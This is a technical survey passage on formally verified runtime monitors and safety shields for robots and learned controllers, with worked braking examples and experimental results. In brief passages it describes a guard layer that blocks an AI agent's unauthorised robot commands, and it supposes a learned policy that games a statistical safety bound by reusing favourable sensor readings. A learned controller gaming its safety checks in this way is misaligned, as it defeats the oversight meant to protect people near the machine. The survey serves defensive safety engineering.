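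The model monitor checks that no cycle lasts longer than T, but only after the cycle ends, which is too late here. A separate timer in the motor controller avoids this problem by starting to brake if no new command arrives within T. VeriPhy also makes long cycles less likely by clearing unused memory in every cycle, instead of letting it build up and cause an occasional long pause.

T has to cover the time from a sensor reading until the next decision takes effect, which is longer than the time between two decisions. Suppose the loop runs exactly every 0.5 s, each sensor reading is 0.1 s old when the command goes out, and the brakes take another 0.1 s to respond. The time T has to cover can then reach 0.7 s, so the proof should use T = 0.7 s, even though the loop is never late.

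### Measuring the robot before trusting the proof

To find T, engineers can record the time of every reading and command while the robot does its normal work, with cameras and logging switched on, and look for the longest delay rather than the average. But an hour of testing covers only 7,200 half-second cycles. If none of them is late, the calculation used earlier for self-driving cars shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one cycle in 2,400 is late. A year of continuous driving could still have about 26,000 late cycles, so the timer is necessary even after careful measurement.

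Braking tests should start from several speeds, because a test at one speed cannot distinguish weak brakes from delayed ones. If the brakes respond after a delay δ and then decelerate the vehicle at B, it stops from speed v in vδ + v²/2B. If it needs 3 m to stop from 5 m/s and 11 m from 10 m/s, then B = 5 m/s² and δ = 0.1 s. The delay should be included in T, and the measured deceleration should be used as B. The tests should include the heaviest load, the most slippery floor and a nearly empty battery. The proof should use the worst result, because it does not guarantee the real robot's safety if the fallback needs more braking than the hardware can deliver.

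Engineers can test the sensor by placing obstacles at known distances and recording the largest error across different surfaces, temperatures and lighting. They should count missed obstacles separately.

Bohrer and colleagues took such measurements when they tried VeriPhy on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. Its control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the distance sensor's driver. The sensor was off by at most 3 cm, and the robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop from its top speed of 25 cm/s. With T = 220 milliseconds, the monitor required 5.5 cm of free space for the robot to keep driving.

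The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and ran two handwritten controllers. The first stopped it in time on its own. The second sped up to 25 cm/s near the obstacle, so the sandbox switched to the fallback about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

The trial shows that the whole toolchain works on cheap hardware, but the robot was slow enough for the model to treat stopping as instantaneous. The sensor also detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The proof assumes that every reading is correct, so it does not cover the missed detections.

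### A car that follows waypoints

The GoPiGo3 model had no steering and no acceleration. In 2019, Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy for a simulated car with both. A planning program gives the car a series of waypoints, and the car drives to each one along a straight line or a circular arc. The model describes the next waypoint's position (x, y) as seen from the car, with x pointing forwards and y to the left:

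`x' = v(ky − 1), y' = −vkx, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0`

Here k is the curvature of the path, or one divided by its radius. On a straight path k is zero, so the waypoint approaches at speed v.

No real car follows such a path exactly. The model therefore widens the path by a tolerance r on each side and counts a waypoint as reached when the car is within r of it. The car is on the widened path if

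`|k|r ≤ 1 ∧ |k(x² + y² − r²)/2 − y| < r`

For a straight path this reduces to |y| < r, so a tolerance of 1 m gives a lane 2 m wide.

Each waypoint has a minimum and a maximum speed, which apply only when the vehicle reaches it. If the example vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a waypoint with a maximum of 5 m/s, it may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the waypoint is at least 15.85 m ahead. That distance includes 5.25 m travelled during the cycle, 9.6 m to slow down from 11 to 5 m/s, and 1 m of tolerance. On a curve, the model multiplies the first two distances by (1 + |k|r)², because the inside of the widened arc is shorter than the outside. With a radius of 20 m, the total rises to about 17.4 m.

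The safety theorem states that the car is within the speed limits whenever it is at a waypoint, and the loop invariant also keeps it on the widened path. Unlike the earlier proofs for ground robots, this proof does not include obstacles, so the car avoids collisions only if the planner chooses paths whose full width is free.

A second theorem establishes liveness, meaning that the model is not so strict that it keeps the car from reaching its goal. However long the car has been driving, if it is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of allowed accelerations takes it to the waypoint within the speed limits. In the proof, the car first brings its speed within the limits and then holds it constant, so it gets steadily closer to the waypoint.

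The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and the liveness proof 589, while KeYmaera X carried out about 280,000 steps automatically. Both proofs also hold for cars with a different T, tolerance or braking power.

#### How often the car left the model

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than the model. A bang-bang controller switched between steering hard left and hard right. A PD controller steered more the further the car was from its path. They ran the PD controller at three speed settings and compared both controllers with amateur human drivers. The tolerance was 1 m. The table gives the average speed and the share of model monitor checks that failed.

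| Controller | Medium turns | Tight turns | Wide curves at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.8 m/s, 18.6% | Did not finish |
| PD, slow | 6.3 m/s, 8.2% | 4.0 m/s, 4.0% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD, medium | 7.2 m/s, 8.5% | 4.4 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD, fast | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.9 m/s, 41.3% | 9.7 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

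The controller monitor rejected far fewer actions, between 0.1% and 4.7%, so most violations came from the car moving differently from the model rather than from forbidden commands.

More aggressive driving broke the model's assumptions more often. On the first two courses, the PD controller's failure rate rose with its speed. The bang-bang controller was the slowest on both, but its rough steering made it fail more checks than any PD setting.

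The car never violated the safety condition in these drives, and Bohrer and colleagues write that the guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the first two courses. On the fast course, two thirds of the checks failed with the PD controllers, so the evidence of safety there comes mainly from testing. The simulation also had no explicit sensor errors, and the proof assumes perfect sensing. Fewer checks would fail with a larger tolerance, but the planner would then have to find wider free paths.

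A learned policy may well drive like the bang-bang controller if its reward depends only on speed and progress, so its developers should record model monitor failures as well as rejected actions during training. A policy can spend much of its time outside the model even if almost all its actions are accepted.

The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that later work put verified execution on a new foundation, constructive hybrid games, to make it more robust and support more kinds of models.

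### LeanSafeHRC and monitors without a model of motion

VeriPhy needs a chain of proofs because the formula and the program are in different languages. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids part of this problem for robots that work next to people. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so he proved his theorems about the same definitions that run. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler and the sensor drivers.

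The monitor checks the distance to the person, the robot's speed and the contact force against fixed limits, and it receives an emergency signal. From these inputs it assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the robot continues at full speed only when the risk level is "safe", and that the monitor always picks the mildest action its rules allow.

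These theorems are about the decision rules. LeanSafeHRC has no model of physical motion, so it doesn't show that the robot can stop in time. Suppose engineers used it for the braking vehicle, with a warning distance of 11 m and a stopping limit of 10 m. At 10 m/s with 11.5 m of free road, the monitor would report "safe". Half a second later, with 6.5 m left, it would correctly order a stop, but the vehicle would hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s, even though every theorem still held. A proof in dL could supply better limits. For a vehicle that never exceeds 10 m/s, the stopping limit would have to be at least 15 m, to cover 5 m of travel during the cycle and 10 m of braking.

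The case study consists of seven made-up situations from collaborative assembly. The monitor let the robot continue in two, slowed it in two, ordered a protective stop in two and an emergency stop in one, all as the rules require. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that checks an AI agent's commands to a robot, also without proving anything about the robot's motion. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. This kind of layer can enforce rules that are hard to write as equations, such as which tools an agent may use, but these failure rates are too high for it to be the only protection against collisions.

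### Learned controllers on real vehicles

Ahn (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, also ran learned controllers under safety constraints on real vehicles, a one-tenth-scale car and a full-size off-road vehicle. His methods aim to minimise constraint violations, a weaker goal than proving that none can occur. The safety filter on Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot had no proof either.

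The VeriPhy trial, by contrast, had proofs down to machine code but used handwritten controllers. None of these trials used a monitor with a complete chain of proofs to check a learned policy on a physical robot.

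## When the world departs from the verified model

Every proof about the braking vehicle assumes that full braking slows it by 5 m/s². Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s with 11 m of free road, and rain has reduced its braking to 4 m/s². According to the model, it needs 10 m to stop, so the loop invariant seems to hold. The vehicle brakes fully, and half a second later its speed is 8 m/s instead of the predicted 7.5 m/s. The model monitor correctly rejects this movement, but the vehicle now has 6.5 m left and needs 8 m to stop, so it crosses the line at about 3.5 m/s.

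The model monitor cannot warn earlier, because it has to measure a movement before comparing it with the plant model. The robot's safe options after the warning depend on what its designers prepared for.

| Response | What the robot does | What this assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Brakes, or takes another action chosen in advance | The fallback still works as modelled, and the invariant still holds | Safety only under these assumptions, which the alarm has put in doubt |
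| Speculation | Tries any action until its motion fits the model again | Nothing | None |
| Several candidate models | Takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate | One candidate is accurate | Safety for unbounded time |
| One model with adjustable bounds | Measures unknown quantities and tightens the bounds on them | The form of the model, the starting bounds and the description of the noise are correct | Safety for unbounded time with probability at least 1 − ε |

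Braking and speculation both begin after the model has failed. To keep a proof, engineers have to allow in advance for more than one possible model of the environment.

### Braking after an alarm

The simplest response to a monitor alarm is to brake. The proof that braking is safe still holds if the model was wrong about something other than the brakes and the new state still satisfies the invariant. The alarm does not indicate whether these conditions are met.

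Suppose the vehicle accelerates from 10 m/s with 19.5 m of free road and reaches 11.3 m/s instead of 11 m/s, with 14.2 m left. The monitor receives the same measurements whether a gust of wind or a downhill slope caused the extra speed. If it was a gust that has now died down, full braking stops the vehicle in 12.8 m. If it was a slope, the slope also reduces the braking from 5 to 4.4 m/s², so the vehicle needs 14.5 m and crosses the line by 34 cm.

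Feng and colleagues model this kind of problem for a train. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the braking vehicle had θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.3 m/s², a command to brake at 5 m/s² would slow it at only 3.7 m/s², and its stopping distance from 10 m/s would be 13.5 m rather than 10 m. Braking would still be the best action, but the old proof would no longer show that it is enough.

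### Letting the learner speculate

When an alarm shows that the last movement did not fit the model, Justified Speculative Control, the training method described earlier, lets the learning algorithm choose any action in the next cycle, including those the controller monitor would reject. Fulton and Platzer reasoned in 2018 that the model that rules out those actions has just proved inaccurate. A banned action may even be the right one. For example, a driver whose wheels lock on ice regains steering by easing off the brake, which a model of a dry road might forbid.

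The freedom ends as soon as a movement fits the model again, but the safety theorem may still not apply. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with 11.5 m of road left when a jolt pushes it 2 m forwards. It now has 9.5 m left and needs 10 m to stop. It can brake exactly as the model predicts, pass every later check by both monitors, and still cross the line at 2.2 m/s. An implementation should therefore also test the invariant before it treats the robot as safe.

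Fulton and Platzer tested speculation on the simulated cruise control described earlier, with the same number of starting states. A fault moved the car two units closer to the car ahead with a probability of 5%.

| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors and speculation | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| 1,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
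| 10,000 | With monitors and speculation | 7 | 12,502 | 339 |
| 10,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | With monitors and speculation | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 100,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

They attribute all the crashes in monitored runs to the injected faults. The difference between the methods is huge, but it is weak evidence about speculation, because plain Q-learning had crashed from about as many starting states without any faults, and the monitors were still filtering actions whenever the last movement fitted the model. More than 96% of the monitored runs also ended with the car far behind its leader, where a jolt of two units does no harm. The experiment did not include a version that simply brakes after an alarm, so it does not show whether speculating is better than braking.

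A variant of the method steers the learner back toward states the model describes. Fulton and Platzer turned the monitor's yes-or-no output into a distance from the modelled behaviour and used this distance as the objective during speculation. For the vehicle that reached 11.3 m/s instead of 11 m/s, the distance could be 0.3 m/s.

| Probability of a fault | Crashes with ordinary speculation | Crashes when rewarded for returning to the model |
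|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The variant did slightly better each time, but counts this small can easily differ by seven through chance. Fulton and Platzer call these experiments preliminary.

### Keeping several candidate models

A year later, Fulton and Platzer published model update learning, a method that keeps a safety proof when nobody knows in advance which model is right. It starts with several models, each with its own proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The braking vehicle might have three, which differ only in the deceleration under full braking: 5 m/s² on a dry road, 4 m/s² on a wet one and 2.5 m/s² on snow. The method works like Justified Speculative Control with two changes. In each control cycle, it discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last movement, and it lets the learning algorithm choose only actions that all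 the remaining models' controller monitors accept.

At 10 m/s, the three models require 17.35 m, 20.4 m and 29.45 m of free road before the vehicle may accelerate, so at first it needs 29.45 m. Then it brakes fully for half a second and slows by 2 m/s, which fits only the wet-road model. The program discards the other two, so the required distance at 10 m/s falls to 20.4 m.

#### Why this is safe

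The safety theorem assumes that one of the starting models is accurate and that every state has at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. If both assumptions hold, every state the robot reaches is safe, however long it runs.

The proof is again by induction. The accurate model's monitor never rejects a real movement, so the program never discards that model. Every action the robot takes has passed the controller monitors of all the remaining models, including the accurate one. The accurate model's proof therefore covers the action, even though nobody knows which model is accurate.

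For the vehicle, full braking is always a shared action, but other problems may have none. For example, if one model predicts that a pedestrian will step left and another predicts that they will step right, the first may allow only a swerve to the right and the second only a swerve to the left.

The assumption that one of the candidate models is accurate is harder to check. If the real braking deceleration is 4.5 m/s², none of the three candidates fits exactly, and the program discards them all after one braking manoeuvre. The published pseudocode then allows every action, because no monitor is left to reject them. This amounts to speculation, and an implementation should brake instead. Sensor noise could have the same effect by making an exact monitor reject the accurate model.

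Adding a broad candidate, such as "braking of at least 2.5 m/s²", avoids this, but measurements of harder braking can't rule that candidate out, so the vehicle would always need 29.45 m.

Discarding a model is also permanent. If the vehicle rules out the wet-road model in sunshine and it then starts to rain, the theorem no longer applies. One remedy is to restore the full set of models from time to time. Fulton and Platzer did this in a simulation where a car crosses an intersection shared with another car, then approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step into the road. The car restores all its models between subtasks. This is safe if every state in which a subtask can end is a safe starting state for the next one.

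#### Choosing actions as experiments

The three models of the vehicle predict the same motion during acceleration, so the correct one can't be identified if the policy never brakes. An active version of the algorithm compares the models' predictions and sometimes requires an action that can rule out a model. It considers only actions that are safe under all the models.

Fulton and Platzer prove that this eventually leaves only the accurate model, with probability one, if for every wrong model, every state has a safe action that can expose it. Without that condition, picking an informative action whenever one exists is not enough. In their counterexample, a program may set a number x to 0 or 1, but only at the start. Under the three candidate models, x then stays constant, grows by 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to x. Setting x to 1 would separate all three models. Setting it to 0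 is also informative, because it can rule out growth by 5 per second, but if x then stays at 0, the program can never tell the other two models apart.

#### Where the candidates come from

Writing and proving every candidate model by hand would take a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer automated changes that turn a proved model and its KeYmaera X proof script into a new model and proof script. One change inserts measured values for symbols such as A and B. Another adds a disturbance to the differential equations and adjusts the guard to match. A third makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle, so the robot has to keep away from the whole circle. A fourth builds a model with simple linear motion, and a controller for it, directly from recorded data. All of this runs offline because it takes too long for a control cycle.

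They tested model update learning on cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's relative acceleration. The factor changed at random between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204 and earned substantially less reward. Both methods used verified monitors, so this comparison does isolate the value of preparing for a wrong model. However, the test included only a kind of change that the car's designers had foreseen.

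### Bounds that tighten as data arrive

A quantity like braking power can take any value in a range, so a finite list of models represents it poorly. Feng and colleagues instead use a single model with unknown quantities and prove the controller safe for every value within adjustable bounds. As the robot takes measurements, the bounds tighten and the robot can choose from more actions.

Suppose the vehicle follows the train equation `v' = θu + φ` from above, and engineers know that θ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and that φ is at most 0.5 m/s² in magnitude. Full braking then slows the vehicle by at least 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s², and a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² produces at most 1.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 24.1 m of free road before it may accelerate. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.1 m/s² in magnitude, it needs only 18.5 m.

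#### What has to be proved in advance

The engineer writes the controller, the plant, the invariant and the rules for updating the bounds. A compiler then produces the formulas to prove. Three of them are the usual ones for a control envelope, with the bounds as an added assumption: the invariant implies safety, still holds after one control cycle, and always leaves the controller at least one action.

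The other two conditions concern the bounds. First, tightening a bound must never make the invariant false, since new information could otherwise reclassify a safe state as unsafe. The vehicle meets this condition because tighter bounds can only increase the braking it can rely on. Second, each update rule must produce a correct bound from correct inputs.

All of these are ordinary dL formulas without probabilities. The four case studies described below produced 32 of them. KeYmaera X could prove 27 automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

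#### An unknown slope

The unknown can also be a whole function. Suppose the vehicle drives over hills, so its acceleration is `a + f(x)`, where f(x) is the effect of the slope at position x. Engineers know that the slope never adds more than 2 m/s² and its effect changes by at most 0.05 m/s² per metre of road.

Under the general limit alone, the vehicle can always brake at 3 m/s² or more, so it can stop from 10 m/s within 16.7 m. Suppose the slope is known to add at most 0.5 m/s² at the vehicle's present position. Over the next 16.7 m, the slope's contribution can rise to at most 0.5 + 0.05 × 16.7 = 1.33 m/s². The vehicle can therefore brake at 3.67 m/s² or more until it stops, which takes at most 13.6 m. Feng and colleagues build this two-step calculation into the invariant. While the vehicle moves, its bound on the slope loosens at the fastest rate the slope could change.

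#### From noisy readings to a bound

A sensor reading of the slope contains an unknown error. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To get an upper bound that is wrong with probability at most ε, the program adds a margin to the reading:

`margin = σz, where z = √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − 2ε)`

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. For ε = 10⁻⁶, z is about 4.75, so with σ = 0.5 m/s² a single reading needs a margin of 2.38 m/s². A reading of 0.3 m/s² gives an upper bound of 2.68 m/s², which is useless because engineers already know that the slope adds at most 2 m/s².

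Averaging n independent readings divides the margin by √n, so with 25 readings the margin is 2.38/5 = 0.48 m/s². If the readings average 0.3 m/s², the new bound is 0.78 m/s².

This assumes that all 25 readings come from the same spot. For readings taken farther back, the program has to add 0.05 m/s² per metre, because the slope may have changed since then. Averaging more readings can therefore make the bound worse. If the vehicle takes a reading every metre, averaging the last 25 with equal weights gives a total allowance of 1.08 m/s², while averaging only the last 13 gives 0.96 m/s².

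An inference policy decides how many readings to combine, how to weight them and what ε to use. It can be a neural network that learns alongside the control policy. Bad choices make the robot slower or more cautious, but they cannot invalidate the guarantee.

#### The error budget and the ban on reusing readings

Each statistical update has a small chance, ε, of producing a wrong bound. The engineer sets a total budget for these chances, and the program subtracts ε from it at each update. With a budget of 10⁻³, the vehicle can make 1,000 updates at ε = 10⁻⁶. After that, it can change its bounds only through updates that involve no statistics, which don't reduce the budget. Driving doesn't use the budget either, so the guarantee has no time limit.

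The calculation is valid only if nobody chooses readings based on their values. Suppose each of 20 readings gives a bound that is independently wrong with probability 5%, and the program keeps the lowest bound. The chance that this bound is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The inference policy may therefore depend on which readings are available and where the robot took them, but not on their values.

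A policy that cannot see the readings could still infer from the vehicle's speed that one was unusually low, because a low reading may let the vehicle accelerate. It could then learn to reuse such readings and leave out the high ones. The program therefore never reuses a reading in a later control cycle, although several updates within one cycle may share it.

#### The safety theorem

The theorem assumes that the plant includes every movement the real robot can make, that the errors are independent and follow the stated distribution, and that the robot starts with correct bounds in a state satisfying the invariant. Under these assumptions, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the total probability allowed for wrong bounds over the run. This holds because the dL proof applies if every bound is correct, and the probability that any bound is wrong is at most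 the sum of the individual probabilities.

If a robot trains in many episodes, each with its own budget, the budgets add up. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode gives a total risk of at most 10⁻³ over 10,000 episodes.

The assumption about noise deserves the most suspicion. If the slope sensor always reads 0.5 m/s² too low, averaging 25 readings reduces the random error but leaves this bias unchanged. The bound is then wrong about 60% of the time instead of once in a million. Engineers would have to test the sensor for bias first or include a limit on the bias in the model.

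Other adaptive shields describe the unknown part of the motion with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating functions from data. Feng and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees depend on assumptions that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. A limit on how quickly a railway's slope changes is easier to check, by surveying the track.

#### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four problems:

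- **Sisyphean Train:** a train carries goods up and down the same hill.
- **Versatile Train:** a train has to adapt to a new track in each episode. The tests cover irregular tracks with accurate sensors and smoother tracks with noisier sensors.
- **Crossing the River:** a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge at night.
- **Revisiting ACAS X:** an aircraft meets another that may or may not be following the rules of a collision-avoidance system.

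The table compares the adaptive shield with a fixed shield, which never tightens its bounds, and with no shield. The numbers are averages over three training runs. The learner never crashed with either shield, so the table gives crashes only for the unshielded learner.

| Case study | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
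|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Versatile Train, irregular tracks | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Versatile Train, smoother tracks | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Crossing the River | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost under the fixed shield. The difference was largest at the river, because a robot that cannot update its knowledge of the bridge can never cross safely. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. On the railway, the learned inference policy combined readings in small batches on irregular tracks and in large batches when the sensor was noisy. It did at least as well as the best handwritten rule in both settings.

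There were no crashes, as the theorem predicts, but this result cannot confirm a risk as low as 10⁻⁷ per episode. Confirming that would take about 30 million crash-free episodes, by the calculation used earlier for self-driving cars. The simulators also satisfied the model's assumptions, so the experiments did not test what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

Shielding, implemented in unoptimised Python, added 2.5% to 14.3% to training time, or at most 2.4 milliseconds per step. Updating the bounds took most of the added time.

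The shield consists of the program that updates the bounds, a controller monitor and a fallback. It has no model monitor, so it would not detect a movement that no permitted values of θ and φ can explain. On a real robot, engineers should add one that uses the widest bounds and brakes when a movement falls outside them.

### Repairing a shield written in temporal logic

Some systems depend on rules about separate events rather than on differential equations. Temporal logic describes sequences of such events with words like "always" and "eventually". In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use a form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. They point out that once an assumption fails, the specification no longer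 defines what the shield should do.

The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump has to run after the water gets high, but must be off after methane appears, because the pump could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

When a program detects such a violation, it pauses the learning agent and repairs the specification. It first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. It then checks whether a controller can still meet the guarantees, and weakens those too if necessary. In the mine, the new rule requires the pump to run only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a controller can always meet the repaired specification under its new assumptions, and that the robot can continue from its current state without getting stuck.

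This theorem is weaker than the ones above, because the repair may remove part of the original guarantee. Dropping the requirement to pump is sensible when the alternative is an explosion. For the braking vehicle, the equivalent repair might let it cross the line when the brakes are weak, which would defeat the purpose of the shield. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to decide which guarantees a repair may weaken.

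When tests in the mine violated the original assumption, the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees every time, while a shield that enforced both original guarantees never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also met them every time, but earned a much lower reward, −1,018 compared with −765 for the adaptive shield. In the video game Seaquest, the tests made a submarine's oxygen run out faster than the specification assumed. The adaptive shield again succeeded every time and earned 59 points, compared with 76 for a shield built with the correct oxygen rule from the start.

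The method requires a finite number of discrete states, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that repeated repairs may be too slow for large specifications. Pausing for a repair also has to be safe, because a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s keeps moving while a program rewrites its rules.

The dynamic shields for unknown terrain described earlier, from Corsi and colleagues, update the map of obstacles rather than the model of the robot's motion. Their theorem requires the obstacles to stay still and the disturbances to remain within fixed limits, so it does not cover a robot whose brakes have weakened. Even with a correct model, the simulated robot sometimes got stuck.

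### Monitors learned from data

Nobody can write reliable equations for some surroundings, such as busy airport runways. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn a hidden Markov model from simulated runs. In this probabilistic model, the system moves between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. Each transition has a range of possible probabilities, which is wide where there are few data.

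The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the highest risk that these probability ranges allow of a violation within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a vehicle on the runway turns towards a landing aircraft's path with a probability between 10% and 30%. If every turn leads to a violation, the monitor reports a risk of 30%.

The estimate is at least as high as that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. Skurka and colleagues prove that, if the model has the right states, the ranges converge to the true values as the number of samples grows without limit. They do not prove that the ranges contain the true values after a given amount of training.

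In a test with two moving robots, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while one that used probability ranges almost never did. The main exception was a board game in which the researchers had withheld part of the state from the learner. In the larger of the two airport problems with reported results, every monitor tested was far from the ideal one. The run on the largest problem did not finish within 12 hours.

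In one of the robot tests, the monitor took 20 milliseconds to estimate risk, which is fast enough for the braking vehicle's half-second cycle. But each estimate covers only a fixed number of steps, and the monitor raises an alarm without choosing a safe action. The monitor also learns from a simulator, so if the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, it will underestimate the risk. It could warn the vehicle that another driver is likely to pull out, but establishing whether the vehicle can stop in time would still require a proof about its own braking.
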